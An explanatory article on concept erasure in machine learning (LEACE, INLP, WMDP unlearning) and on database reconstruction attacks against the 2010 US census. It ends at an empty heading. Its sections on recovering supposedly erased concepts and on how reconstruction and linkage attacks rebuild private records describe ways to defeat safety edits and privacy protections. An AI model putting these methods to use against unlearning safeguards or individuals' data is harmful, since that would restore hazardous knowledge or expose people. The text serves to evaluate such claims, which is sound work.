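# What database reconstruction attacks imply for claims that a concept was erased

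## What it means to say a concept was erased, and why database privacy bears on it

Concept erasure means editing a machine-learning model, or the numbers it computes from its input, so that nobody can read a chosen property from the result. The property might be the gender of a person described in a text, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Much of the early work aimed at fairness, since a program that cannot detect gender cannot sort job applicants by it. Researchers have since used erasure to study what models rely on and to make them harder to misuse. The older field of database privacy addresses a related problem, how to publish statistics about a population without exposing the people in it. Combining people's data into totals does not protect them enough, although statistical agencies assumed for about half a century that it did. The way that assumption failed suggests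 what to check when someone claims that a concept has been erased.

One example of an erasure claim is "LEACE erased gender from these embeddings". An embedding is the list of numbers a model computes for a piece of text, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a formula for editing such lists. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tested it on short biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. They ran the biographies through BERT, a language model from Google, and edited the resulting embeddings. Logistic regression, a standard method that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers, then did no better than chance at predicting gender. It still predicted profession correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% before the edit.

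In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to nearly the same set of biographies and the same model, but tested the result with a small neural network. LEACE removed one dimension out of 768, and the network's accuracy at recovering gender fell only from 99.4% to 98.6%. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5%.

Both results are correct, but the claim was incomplete because it did not specify which predictors it covered. Belrose and colleagues define success relative to a stated family of predictors, and their subtitle includes the word "linear". The claim becomes misleading when a summary omits that word.

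The claim also leaves out what the reader already knows and what else the reader has received. The edited embeddings still reveal a person's profession, by design, and anyone who knows that most nurses are women can use profession to guess gender. LEACE changes the embeddings but not BERT, so someone who also has the text of the biographies can run it through BERT again and get the original embeddings back. The proof supports a much narrower claim, which is roughly that no linear predictor given only these edited embeddings, and no other information about the people, can get a lower expected loss on gender than the best constant guess. ("Loss" here means a convex penalty for wrong predictions, such as the one logistic regression minimises.)

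### Representations, readers and erasers

An input's representation, also called its embedding or activation, is the vector of numbers that a model computes for it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a public set of word vectors that a program had learned from Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, and the difference between two vectors reflects how the words are related. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

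The program picked up gender from which words occur near each other, and spread it over many of the 300 numbers in each vector. A concept, written Z, is a labelled property of this kind that someone wants to make unreadable. An eraser is a function that takes representations and returns edited ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that much of the gender information lies along one direction, roughly the line from "he" to "she". Their eraser subtracts the component along that direction from each gender-neutral word's vector, so that "nurse" ends up equally far from "he" and "she".

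A reader is any predictor that tries to recover the concept from the edited vectors, and a probe is a reader trained as a test. The test involves training the probe on some labelled representations, scoring it on others it has not seen, and comparing its score with that of always guessing the most common label. A higher score proves that the concept is still readable, but a failure proves only that this kind of predictor, with this much training data, found nothing. Any stronger claim of erasure needs a proof that covers a whole reader class, meaning a family of predictors such as all linear ones.

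A linear reader multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one of those numbers is −1 for half the men, +1 for the other half, and 0 for all women. Both groups average zero, and no single cut-off separates them. Squaring the number separates them perfectly. Unlike a linear reader, a neural network can learn to do something like squaring.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the word vectors had this sort of problem. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender association before debiasing, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It recovered the words' original gender association 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3% on the untouched vectors. Even without gender labels, a clustering program split the 1,000 most biased words by gender with 92.5% accuracy. This was possible because subtracting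 one direction leaves most distances between words unchanged. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but was still next to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the method mostly hid the bias.

A later comparison clearly shows this dependence on the reader. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) measures gender in BERT's embedding space in three ways before and after applying RLACE, another linear eraser. The accuracy of a linear probe drops from 99.95% to 48.7%, slightly worse than a coin toss, so someone who ran only the probe would have reported complete success. But a standard test of word associations moves only from 1.17 to 1.13, and a measure based on each word's neighbours moves only from 0.638 to 0.601.

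### Records, tables and adversaries

A census collects one record per person, listing details such as the person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Agencies keep these records confidential and publish tables that count how many people share some combination of characteristics. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how much safer the US Census Bureau considered tables than individual records. For 2010, the Bureau released only a sample of individual records, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people, but it released tables for single census blocks, some of which had one resident.

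Suppose three people live on a census block. One table lists two residents aged 30 to 34 and one aged 70 to 74, another lists two women and one man, and a third counts two women under 65. No table contains anybody's record, but together they show that the residents are two women in their early thirties and a man in his early seventies. Rebuilding records from statistics is a reconstruction attack. If the attacker also has a voter list with names, ages and addresses, they can match it to the rebuilt records to find the man's name, which is a linkage attack. Abowd and colleagues, most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, carried out both kinds of attack on the real 2010 census tables, and the Bureau changed its method for 2020.

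Privacy researchers call the person doing this the adversary, without implying that such a person exists. A writer who uses the term has to state a threat model, which specifies what the adversary receives (the release), already knows (side information), can compute, and wants. The claim about gender lacked these items, and the two vocabularies correspond fairly well.

| Database privacy | Concept erasure |
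|---|---|
| A person's record, or one attribute in it | The concept, such as gender |
| The published table | The erased representation |
| The permitted query, such as a count | The reader class, such as all linear predictors |
| An auxiliary dataset, such as a voter list | Side information, such as the person's profession |

The comparison in the third row is the loosest. An agency that answers queries can refuse some of them, but anyone who receives a file of embeddings can run any reader on it. The reader class therefore defines which readers the proof covers, but doesn't limit which ones an adversary can use. In this respect an erasure guarantee is weaker than the census rules were, because the Bureau controlled which counts it published.

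The parallel in the second row is also limited, because a census table pools many people, while an erased representation is still a separate vector of hundreds of numbers for each person. So no theorem about census tables proves that erased embeddings must leak information, but the parallel is useful as a source of attacks to try.

### Three things people call erasure

The biographies are an example of removing a property from representations. The edit changes the vectors the model produces and leaves the model itself unchanged.

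Removing the influence of training records is a different task. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company must deal with a model that has already learned from it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trace "machine unlearning" to such privacy concerns and note that most of its methods aimed at specific samples or facts. The natural standard is the retraining baseline, the model that would have resulted had the company never used the data. Meeting that standard has little to do with erasing a concept, since a company could delete one woman's biography, retrain from scratch, and still have a model whose embeddings reveal gender almost perfectly.

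The third job is removing knowledge from a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. Li and colleagues wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They then retrained part of a model to move its internal representations of hazardous text towards those of a novice, a method they first called CUT and later RMU. On an open model called Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points.

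The main adversary in that work reaches the model through a company's interface and sees only its outputs. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the model's internals, found them barely better than chance, and took this as a sign that the method does more than hide the knowledge. Given the biographies, that inference looks weak, because linear probes are only one class of reader. Their failure against CUT still carries some information, since CUT does not aim at linear probes, whereas LEACE defeats them by construction.

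A paper's label doesn't reliably show which kind of erasure its method performs, so it is safer to ask what the method changed and what the adversary can see. Li and colleagues list the erasure of gender among unlearning methods. In work on image generators, "concept erasure" usually means editing the model so that it stops producing images of something, which puts it with the removal of knowledge from weights. Erasure has been overclaimed there too. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites several attacks that recovered supposedly erased concepts.

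### From the 2003 theorem to hazardous knowledge

The theory of reconstruction came well before the census attack. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) modelled a database as a string of bits, one per person, and a query as a request for the sum over a chosen subset. Dwork and Nissim summarize the result in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*: unless the number of queries grows more slowly than the database, protecting people requires so much random noise that the answers become almost useless.

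Differential privacy followed in 2006. Microsoft's *Database Privacy* describes the intuition that a system should behave in essentially the same way whether or not any one individual takes part. Differential privacy addresses leaks that passwords and access rules cannot stop. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* traces its origin to settings where privacy remains hard even after every access-control problem is solved.

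Concept erasure started later and went through some of the same stages. Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased word vectors in 2016 according to one measure of bias, and by 2019 Gonen and Goldberg had recovered most of what that measure missed. LEACE followed in 2023 with a proof of exact erasure against linear readers. That same year, twenty years after the theorem, Abowd and colleagues published what they describe as the first demonstration by a national statistical agency that reconstruction works at scale. Work on unlearning hazardous knowledge grew quickly in 2024 with the WMDP questions, which researchers still use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) scores its method by accuracy on them.

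Linear readers are still the only ones that a practical eraser has been proven to stop. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, state the field's goal as protection against all adversaries and find that earlier methods fall short of it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduce the accuracy of nonlinear probes for gender in the BERT biographies to about 56%, close to chance, while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. They also prove that their approach would stop every reader if training met two ideal conditions exactly, but they acknowledge that real training is not guaranteed to meet them.

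### The order in which to test a claim

To assess any of these claims, an evaluator should ask how much the release adds to what a particular adversary could already work out about the concept. If the claim comes with a proof, the evaluator can start by reading its conditions, which takes little effort and often shows which readers the proof doesn't cover. The evaluator can then try attacks drawn from past work on database reconstruction, such as using stronger readers, combining several outputs as the census attackers combined tables, and adding side information. The evaluator can also compare the system before and after the deletion, since the difference between two releases can reveal information that neither reveals alone.

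No number of failed attacks can guarantee that a concept was erased, so the next question is whether differential privacy, or some condition that holds against every reader, could provide that guarantee, and how much usefulness would be lost. Hazardous knowledge in weights comes last because it is the hardest case. An adversary who has the weights can resume training as well as read them.

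## What a proof of linear erasure establishes

The proof behind LEACE shows that if the women in a dataset have exactly the same average representation as the men, no linear predictor of gender can get a lower expected loss on that dataset than the best constant guess. If the averages differ at all, some linear predictor can. LEACE makes the averages equal and otherwise changes the representations as little as possible. How much protection this gives depends on how success at predicting gender is measured and on which data.

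### The definition

The representation $X$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and the concept $Z$ sorts inputs into $k$ classes. A linear predictor computes $b + AX$, a vector with one score per class, where $A$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties, as with squared error.

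When $A$ is zero, the predictor ignores its input and gives everyone the same scores. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues say that $X$ linearly guards $Z$ when no linear predictor can improve on the best such constant $c$, whichever convex loss one picks:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b + AX, Z)] \;\ge\; \inf_{c}\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(c, Z)] \quad \text{for all } A, b.$$

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had earlier called a dataset linearly guarded when no linear classifier could predict the label better than guessing the majority class. This earlier definition is a condition on accuracy, and some data fail it while satisfying the newer one.

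Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats the best constant under any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean representation, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$.
- Every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with membership of every class, which in matrix form is $\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$.
- Every linear predictor gives the same average output in each class.

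The conditions on means and covariances are nearly the same statement. If $Z_j$ is 1 for members of class $j$ and 0 for everyone else, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = \mathbb{P}(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big),$$

and since every class has some members, the left side is zero exactly when the two means agree. Someone who has the edited representations and the labels can therefore check linear guardedness by comparing averages, without training any probe. For a concept that takes continuous values, such as age, the guarantee is narrower and covers only squared error.

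### Why equal averages stop a linear reader

The proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average. Take any linear predictor and replace each person's scores with the average scores of their class. By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss cannot go up. Because the predictor is linear, a class's average scores are the scores it would give to the class's average representation. If all classes share one average representation, everyone now gets the same scores, so the predictor has become a constant guess. The original predictor did no better than that constant. In symbols,

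$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b + AX, Z)] \ge \mathbb{E}_Z[\mathcal{L}(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z], Z)] = \mathbb{E}_Z[\mathcal{L}(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X], Z)] \ge \inf_c \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(c, Z)].$$

The argument requires a convex loss for the first inequality and a linear predictor for the next step, which moves the average inside the predictor. That second step fails for a neural network, whose average output generally differs from its output at the average input. It also fails for a second classifier that takes a linear classifier's probabilities as input.

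The proof of the converse starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the loss of logistic regression. At that point, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights for class $i$ is proportional to the difference between the mean representation of class $i$ and that of all other examples. If that difference is not zero, a small change to the weights in the right direction lowers the loss. Ordinary logistic regression can therefore use any remaining gap between the means, however small.

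Shrinking a direction therefore does not erase it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) analyses a soft filter that scales down some directions of a language model's activations without deleting them. Such a filter is invertible, so a newly trained linear probe can compensate with larger weights.

### How LEACE makes the averages equal

LEACE is an affine eraser, meaning it multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, $r(x) = Px + b$. The covariance between the edited representation and the concept is $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, so the eraser succeeds exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Each column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ points from the overall mean towards the mean of one class, and $P$ must map all of these directions to zero.

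Linear erasure of a concept with $k$ classes removes at most $k-1$ independent directions. The class means, weighted by class size, average to the overall mean, so their weighted differences from it sum to zero and the last can be computed from the others. Binary gender takes one direction, which is why LEACE removed only one of 768 dimensions from the biographies. A tag set with 18 parts of speech takes 17 directions.

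Many matrices satisfy the condition, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything. LEACE is the choice that minimises the mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\|r(X) - X\|^2$, and it takes five steps:

1. Centre the representation by subtracting the overall mean, $x - \mathbb{E}[X]$.
2. Whiten it. Multiplying by $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of $X$ and $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, gives every direction that varies a variance of one and removes the correlations between coordinates.
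3. Project the result onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. This picks out the part that correlates with the concept. Call the projection $\Pi$.
4. Unwhiten that part by multiplying by $W^{+}$.
5. Subtract it from the original $x$.

Together they give the formula

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Fitting the formula requires labelled data, but applying it to a new input does not.

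A small example from the appendix of *LEACE* shows what the whitening does. Let the representation be $(X_1, X_2)$, where $X_1$ and $Z$ are independent coin flips with values $-1$ and $+1$, and $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Only $X_2$ depends on $Z$. Setting $X_2$ to zero erases $Z$ but moves the representation by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces $X_2$ with a copy of $X_1$, which is also independent of $Z$ but closer to the original value, so the mean squared distance is only 1. Whitening lets the formula use such correlations between coordinates to restore as much of the deleted coordinate as the others can predict without making $Z$ linearly predictable again.

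Earlier linear erasers had the same goal. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. R-LACE (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, 2022) sets up a game between a linear predictor, trained to lower its loss, and a projection, chosen to raise that loss. Spectral attribute removal (SAL; Shao, Ziser and Cohen, *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, 2022) decomposes the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and deletes the directions that covary most with the concept. Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), deletes the direction between two class means.

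The theorem about averages shows that mean projection, and SAL if it deletes enough directions, also achieve linear guardedness exactly, though they alter the representation more. INLP is less reliable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that for linear regression, the direction that best predicts a concept generally differs from the direction that must be deleted to erase it, so INLP can delete more dimensions than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

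*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows a similar gap on other data when it tries to erase, from five language models, the signal for whether a statement is correct. It scores the readers by AUROC, the probability that a reader ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. R-LACE brings the score to between 0.48 and 0.51, while 32 rounds of INLP leave it between 0.58 and 0.75. A claim of "linear erasure" should therefore name the method, since only some methods come with the proof.

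### Four points that LEACE leaves unchanged

Consider a dataset of four equally likely inputs, each with two numbers.

| Input | $Z$ | Product of the numbers | Sum of the numbers | Guess "1 if the sum exceeds 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, correct |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0, wrong |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0, correct |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0, correct |

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the data's covariance with the concept is already zero. LEACE has no direction to remove and returns the four points unchanged. The data are linearly guarded, but multiplying each point's two coordinates gives $Z$ without error.

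The result in the last column of the table is more surprising because that rule is linear. It adds the two numbers and applies a cut-off, and it gets 75% right, compared with 50% for a constant guess. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy counts the mistake at (−1, −1) as a single error no matter how far the score is on the wrong side, whereas a convex loss grows as the miss gets worse. For a predictor that outputs $\tfrac{1}{2} + a(x_1 + x_2)$, the average squared-error loss is $\tfrac{1}{4} + 2a^2$. This is lowest when $a = 0$, so the best predictor of this form ignores the input. By the accuracy-based definition of 2020, these four points are not linearly guarded.

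The gap can be much wider than 75% against 50%. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is 0 for every woman, $+1$ for 99 men out of 100, and $-99$ for the remaining man. Both groups average zero, so the number linearly guards gender. A cut-off at 0.5 still classifies 99.5% of a balanced population correctly. Logistic regression would miss this cut-off, because minimising its convex loss produces the constant guess, but an adversary who searched directly for the most accurate cut-off would find it.

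The score in this example also has an AUROC above chance, because 99% of men rank above every woman. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a linear score can be informative as measured by AUROC even when the group means are equal.

The same distinction affects fairness. Linear guardedness gives each class the same average score, but decisions usually depend on whether a score passes a cut-off. In the table, the rule selects half of one class and nobody from the other.

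### The data used for fitting, and everyone else

The theorem applies to the distribution that supplied the means and covariances, which in practice is a finite sample. LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal in that sample, but they will differ slightly for new people from the same population.

He and colleagues estimate by how much. Suppose an engineer fits the eraser to $n$ people, a fraction $p$ of whom have the concept, and measures everything in whitened coordinates. Each coordinate of the estimated difference between the class means then carries a random error with variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$. The eraser deletes the estimated direction completely, but the estimate points slightly the wrong way, so some of the true difference survives in the other $d-1$ directions. Its squared length is roughly

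$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

As long as the original signal was strong compared with the error, the result doesn't depend on its strength, only on the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. He and colleagues convert this into a rough ceiling on the AUROC of a linear reader, assuming bell-shaped classes. For 768 dimensions and a balanced concept, the ceiling is about 0.65 with 10,000 fitting examples and about 0.55 with 100,000. If only 5% of the 10,000 people have the concept, it rises to about 0.82. A real attacker would do worse because they have to learn the surviving direction from their own data.

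He et al. ran their experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They chose 85 pairs of attributes, treated one of each pair as the concept to erase, and ran the photographs through four image models. When they trained and scored a linear probe on the same data used to fit the eraser, its AUROC was exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and neural networks scored far higher.

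Once the class averages match, a fully trained logistic regression gives everyone the same score. The exact 0.5 follows from this algebra, so it is no evidence that the erasure worked on anyone outside the data used to fit the eraser. Evaluators told that "probes fell to chance" should ask which data the probes used. A sound test needs separate examples for fitting the eraser, training the probe and scoring it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* follows this design, with 120, 40 and 40 examples, and reports the result as reduced linear accessibility on held-out data rather than as absence of information.

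Someone releasing a fixed file of embeddings can avoid the sampling error by fitting the eraser to that file, which makes the averages in it equal. This doesn't work for an eraser inside a running model, which keeps receiving new inputs. Even in a fixed file, the averages are guaranteed to be equal only for the file as a whole, and Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may still be readable among the nurses alone.

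### When the reader is known and linear

The guarantee is most useful when only a known linear predictor will use the representation. Many classifiers have a linear last layer, so *Null It Out* proposes inserting an eraser just before it. If nobody else receives the representation, it does not matter that a neural network could recover the concept.

A claim about fairness still needs its own measurement. In the biographies experiment, Belrose and colleagues compared how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of men and of women. The typical gap between the sexes across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings. A gap can remain because equal average scores over the whole population do not guarantee equal success rates within each profession.

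### Erasure as an experiment

LEACE is also useful for testing whether a model relies on a concept. A probe can show that a model's activations contain a property, but the model may never use it. Researchers therefore erase the property and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The weights stay fixed during the experiment and nobody trains a new reader, so there is no adversary in the usual sense.

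The small size of the edit matters because deleting hundreds of dimensions would damage almost any model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted missing words. With LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions, the damage was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. With INLP, which removed 360, the damage peaked at layer 6, and it is hard to say how much of it came from losing that information.

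Erasing a concept at a single layer may not keep it erased in later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applies LEACE to a quantity related to spatial extent. After one more attention sub-layer, a linear probe could read the quantity nearly as well as it could without the erasure. The experiment doesn't show whether the model recomputed the same representation from what remained or formed a different one.

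Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced alongside LEACE, deals with this by erasing at every layer. The procedure fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, applies it, passes the edited activations to the next layer, and repeats these steps through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might no longer match them. At some layers of some models, the activations also grew until the computation failed, because LEACE can lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues fixed that by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection that meets the same condition on $\Sigma_{XZ}$.

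"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" reports an experiment that scrubbed parts of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, and measured how many bits each model needed to predict a byte of text, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the damage came from losing these particular directions. Scrubbing with SAL instead of LEACE raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequency without context. Using SAL alone would therefore have overstated how much the models depend on grammar. LEACE may overstate it too, since it also left three of the four Pythia models worse than their frequency baseline.

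Later work uses both the method and the random control. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubs syntactic features to test whether models need them for translation and for turning sentences into logical forms. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies LEACE to BERT one layer at a time and compares it with random erasures of matching size. Removing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on one task from 59% to 45.7%. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a feature as used only if erasing it hurts more than random erasure does. Its eraser skips the whitening step, so the proof that LEACE makes the smallest possible change does not apply to it. When a paper calls its method "LEACE-style", it is worth checking for differences like this.

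These experiments provide stronger evidence when erasure changes a model's behaviour than when it doesn't. If erasing a concept changes behaviour much more than random erasure does, the model was probably using something in the directions that LEACE removed. If behaviour stays the same, the model may still be using the concept, because its nonlinear layers can compute something like the product in the four-point example from activations that LEACE left unchanged.

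## How published totals were turned back into individual records

A proof of linear erasure covers one kind of reader looking at one set of vectors. Statistical agencies used to check their publications in a similarly narrow way, one table or a few at a time. But two answers that are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. Suppose an employer asks its health insurer how many employees who joined before 10 December have lupus, and the answer is 417. It then asks the same about employees who joined before 11 December, and the answer is 418. If only one person joined on the 10th, the employer now knows that this person has lupus. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter on data privacy, calls this a difference attack. A rule against publishing small counts wouldn't stop it, because both counts are large.

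Adding a little error to each answer would stop this particular attack. Dinur and Nissim's 2003 theorem shows how much error it takes to stop someone who asks many questions.

### The reconstruction theorem

Each of $n$ people has one secret bit, for example 1 if they have lupus and 0 if they don't. The attacker knows who is in the database, and can name any group of these people and ask how many have a 1. The database's owner replies with a number that may be wrong by at most $E$. Writing $s_j$ for person $j$'s bit and $a_S$ for the answer about group $S$,

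$$\Big|\,a_S - \sum_{j \in S} s_j\,\Big| \le E \quad \text{for every group } S.$$

The attacker asks for the total of every possible group, then looks for a list of bits whose totals are all within $E$ of the answers. At least one such list exists, because the true list meets this condition. According to the theorem, any list that meets it is wrong about at most $4E$ people.

Suppose there are 100 people, $E = 2$, and the attacker considers a list that wrongly marks five healthy people as having lupus. One of the questions was about exactly those five. Their true total is 0, so the answer was at most 2. The list's total for them is 5, at least 3 away from the answer, so the attacker discards the list.

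The general proof uses the same step twice. Let $c$ be a list that fits, and let $F$ be the group of people to whom $c$ wrongly gives a 1. Their true total is 0, so $a_F \le E$. Their total in $c$ is $|F|$, which must be within $E$ of $a_F$, so $|F| \le 2E$. Now let $M$ be the group to whom $c$ wrongly gives a 0. Their true total is $|M|$, so $a_M \ge |M| - E$. Their total in $c$ is 0, so $a_M \le E$, and therefore $|M| \le 2E$. The list is wrong only about the people in $F$ and $M$, so it is wrong about at most $4E$ people.

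The attacker doesn't need to know who belongs to $F$ or $M$, because they have asked about every group, including those two. The proof makes no assumption about how the owner chooses the errors, so cleverly designed noise protects the data no better than any other noise with the same maximum.

An attacker who guesses each bit by tossing a coin gets about half of them right. In a database of 1,000 people, the owner can keep a better attacker from getting more than 60% right only by making at least one answer wrong by 100 or more. *What is Aggregate?* points out that an error of this size, a tenth of the database, makes an answer useless for most purposes.

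### Fewer questions and smaller errors

With 1,000 people, the number of possible groups has 302 digits, so nobody could ask about all of them. Dinur and Nissim also proved a practical version. As *What is Aggregate?* presents it, the attacker asks only $20n$ questions and picks each group by tossing a coin for every person. With overwhelming probability, every list that fits the answers is then wrong about at most $256E^2$ people.

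This bound is useful when $E$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. For a database of a million people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000. If every answer is right to within 10, the attacker needs 20 million questions and recovers more than 97% of the bits. A more careful proof would lower both constants.

The square root arises because errors in a list partly cancel. Suppose a list is wrong about $m$ people. In a random group, some of these errors may raise the list's total while others lower it, but the total still typically differs from the true one by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$ or more. Once $m$ exceeds $256E^2$, each question has at least a one-in-ten chance of ruling out the list. The probability that none of the $20n$ questions rules it out is at most $(9/10)^{20n}$, which is less than $2^{-2n}$. There are only $2^n$ lists, so the probability that any list this bad remains is below $2^{-n}$.

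Checking all $2^n$ lists would still take too long. A faster attacker lets each bit take any value from 0 to 1, finds the best fit by linear programming, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. This takes time polynomial in $n$, and the accuracy guarantee is only slightly weaker.

A statistician would also expect an error of about $\sqrt{n}$ from surveying a random sample, so the attack works whenever the published figures are noticeably more precise than that. But stopping the attack doesn't necessarily protect people. Suppose the owner computes every answer from a random fifth of the records and multiplies by five. The errors come out slightly above $\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker can only guess about everyone outside the sample, but the people in the sample are as exposed as before.

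### An example to solve by hand

Published tables usually contain exact figures, and a few of them can be enough to reconstruct individual records. *What is Aggregate?* describes an invented census block where three males live. Before seeing any statistics, an attacker who assumes nobody is older than 122 faces 317,750 possible combinations of ages.

One table gives the median age of the three males as 30. The youngest is therefore between 0 and 30 and the oldest between 30 and 122, which leaves 31 × 93 = 2,883 combinations. The same table gives their mean age as 34, so the three ages add up to 102, and those of the youngest and oldest add up to 72. Each possible age for the youngest then fixes the age of the oldest, which leaves 31 combinations.

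Suppose another table shows that two of the three are Black and that those two have a mean age of 28. Their ages add up to 56, so the third male is 46. One of the two must be 30, the median, which makes the other 26. The attacker now has all three ages and knows which one belongs to the male who isn't Black.

### How the 2010 census protected its records

The main protection for the 2010 data was record swapping. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Census Bureau chose households that stood out on their block, and was more likely to choose those on small blocks. It swapped their data with that of similar households elsewhere, then computed its tables from the swapped file. Someone who found a lone Asian resident in a block's table could not be sure that this person lived there.

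According to Keller and Abowd's *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality* (2023), the Bureau often considered that doubt enough protection for tables. It worried more about individual records, because an outsider can match those directly to a file of names. It therefore gave those records further protection, including capping extreme values, but produced the block tables directly from the swapped file.

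Swapping left most records unchanged. When Abowd and colleagues compared the swapped file with the original answers, using age groups instead of exact ages, 96.4% of records agreed. On blocks with fewer than ten people, 74% agreed.

### Rebuilding the records

The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of those sets, containing about 5 billion statistics, to rebuild each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Every number in a table is a sum over records, so the tables form a system of equations whose unknowns are the numbers of people of each type on each block. Abowd and colleagues gave these equations to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and took the first solution it found.

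Two tables together list exactly how many males and females each block has in each of 38 age groups, so only race, ethnicity and exact age remain uncertain. On one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, the tables show 16 residents, of whom 12 are Black, four White and none Hispanic. Other tables break down the Black and White residents by sex and age. Only one set of 16 records fits all of these figures, and its only male aged 67 to 69 is White. Anyone who knows which man on the block is that age can learn the race and ethnicity on his record in the swapped file.

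An attacker needs a way to tell whether a solution is correct. Abowd and colleagues used a program to find the two solutions for a block that differ in as many records as possible. If the greatest possible difference is zero, there is only one solution, and it must be the set of records from which the Bureau made the tables. There was only one solution for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. The check uses only published data, so an outsider could run it. Over the whole country, no alternative solution could change more than 20.1% of the records.

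More tables make the result more certain. With 32 of the 34 table sets, only 65% of blocks had a single solution, and those blocks had 14.3 million fewer residents than the single-solution blocks found with all 34 sets.

The certainty applies to the swapped file and to age groups, not exact ages. When Abowd and colleagues compared the rebuilt records with people's real answers, 91.9% matched by age group but only 46.6% by exact age.

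### From records to names

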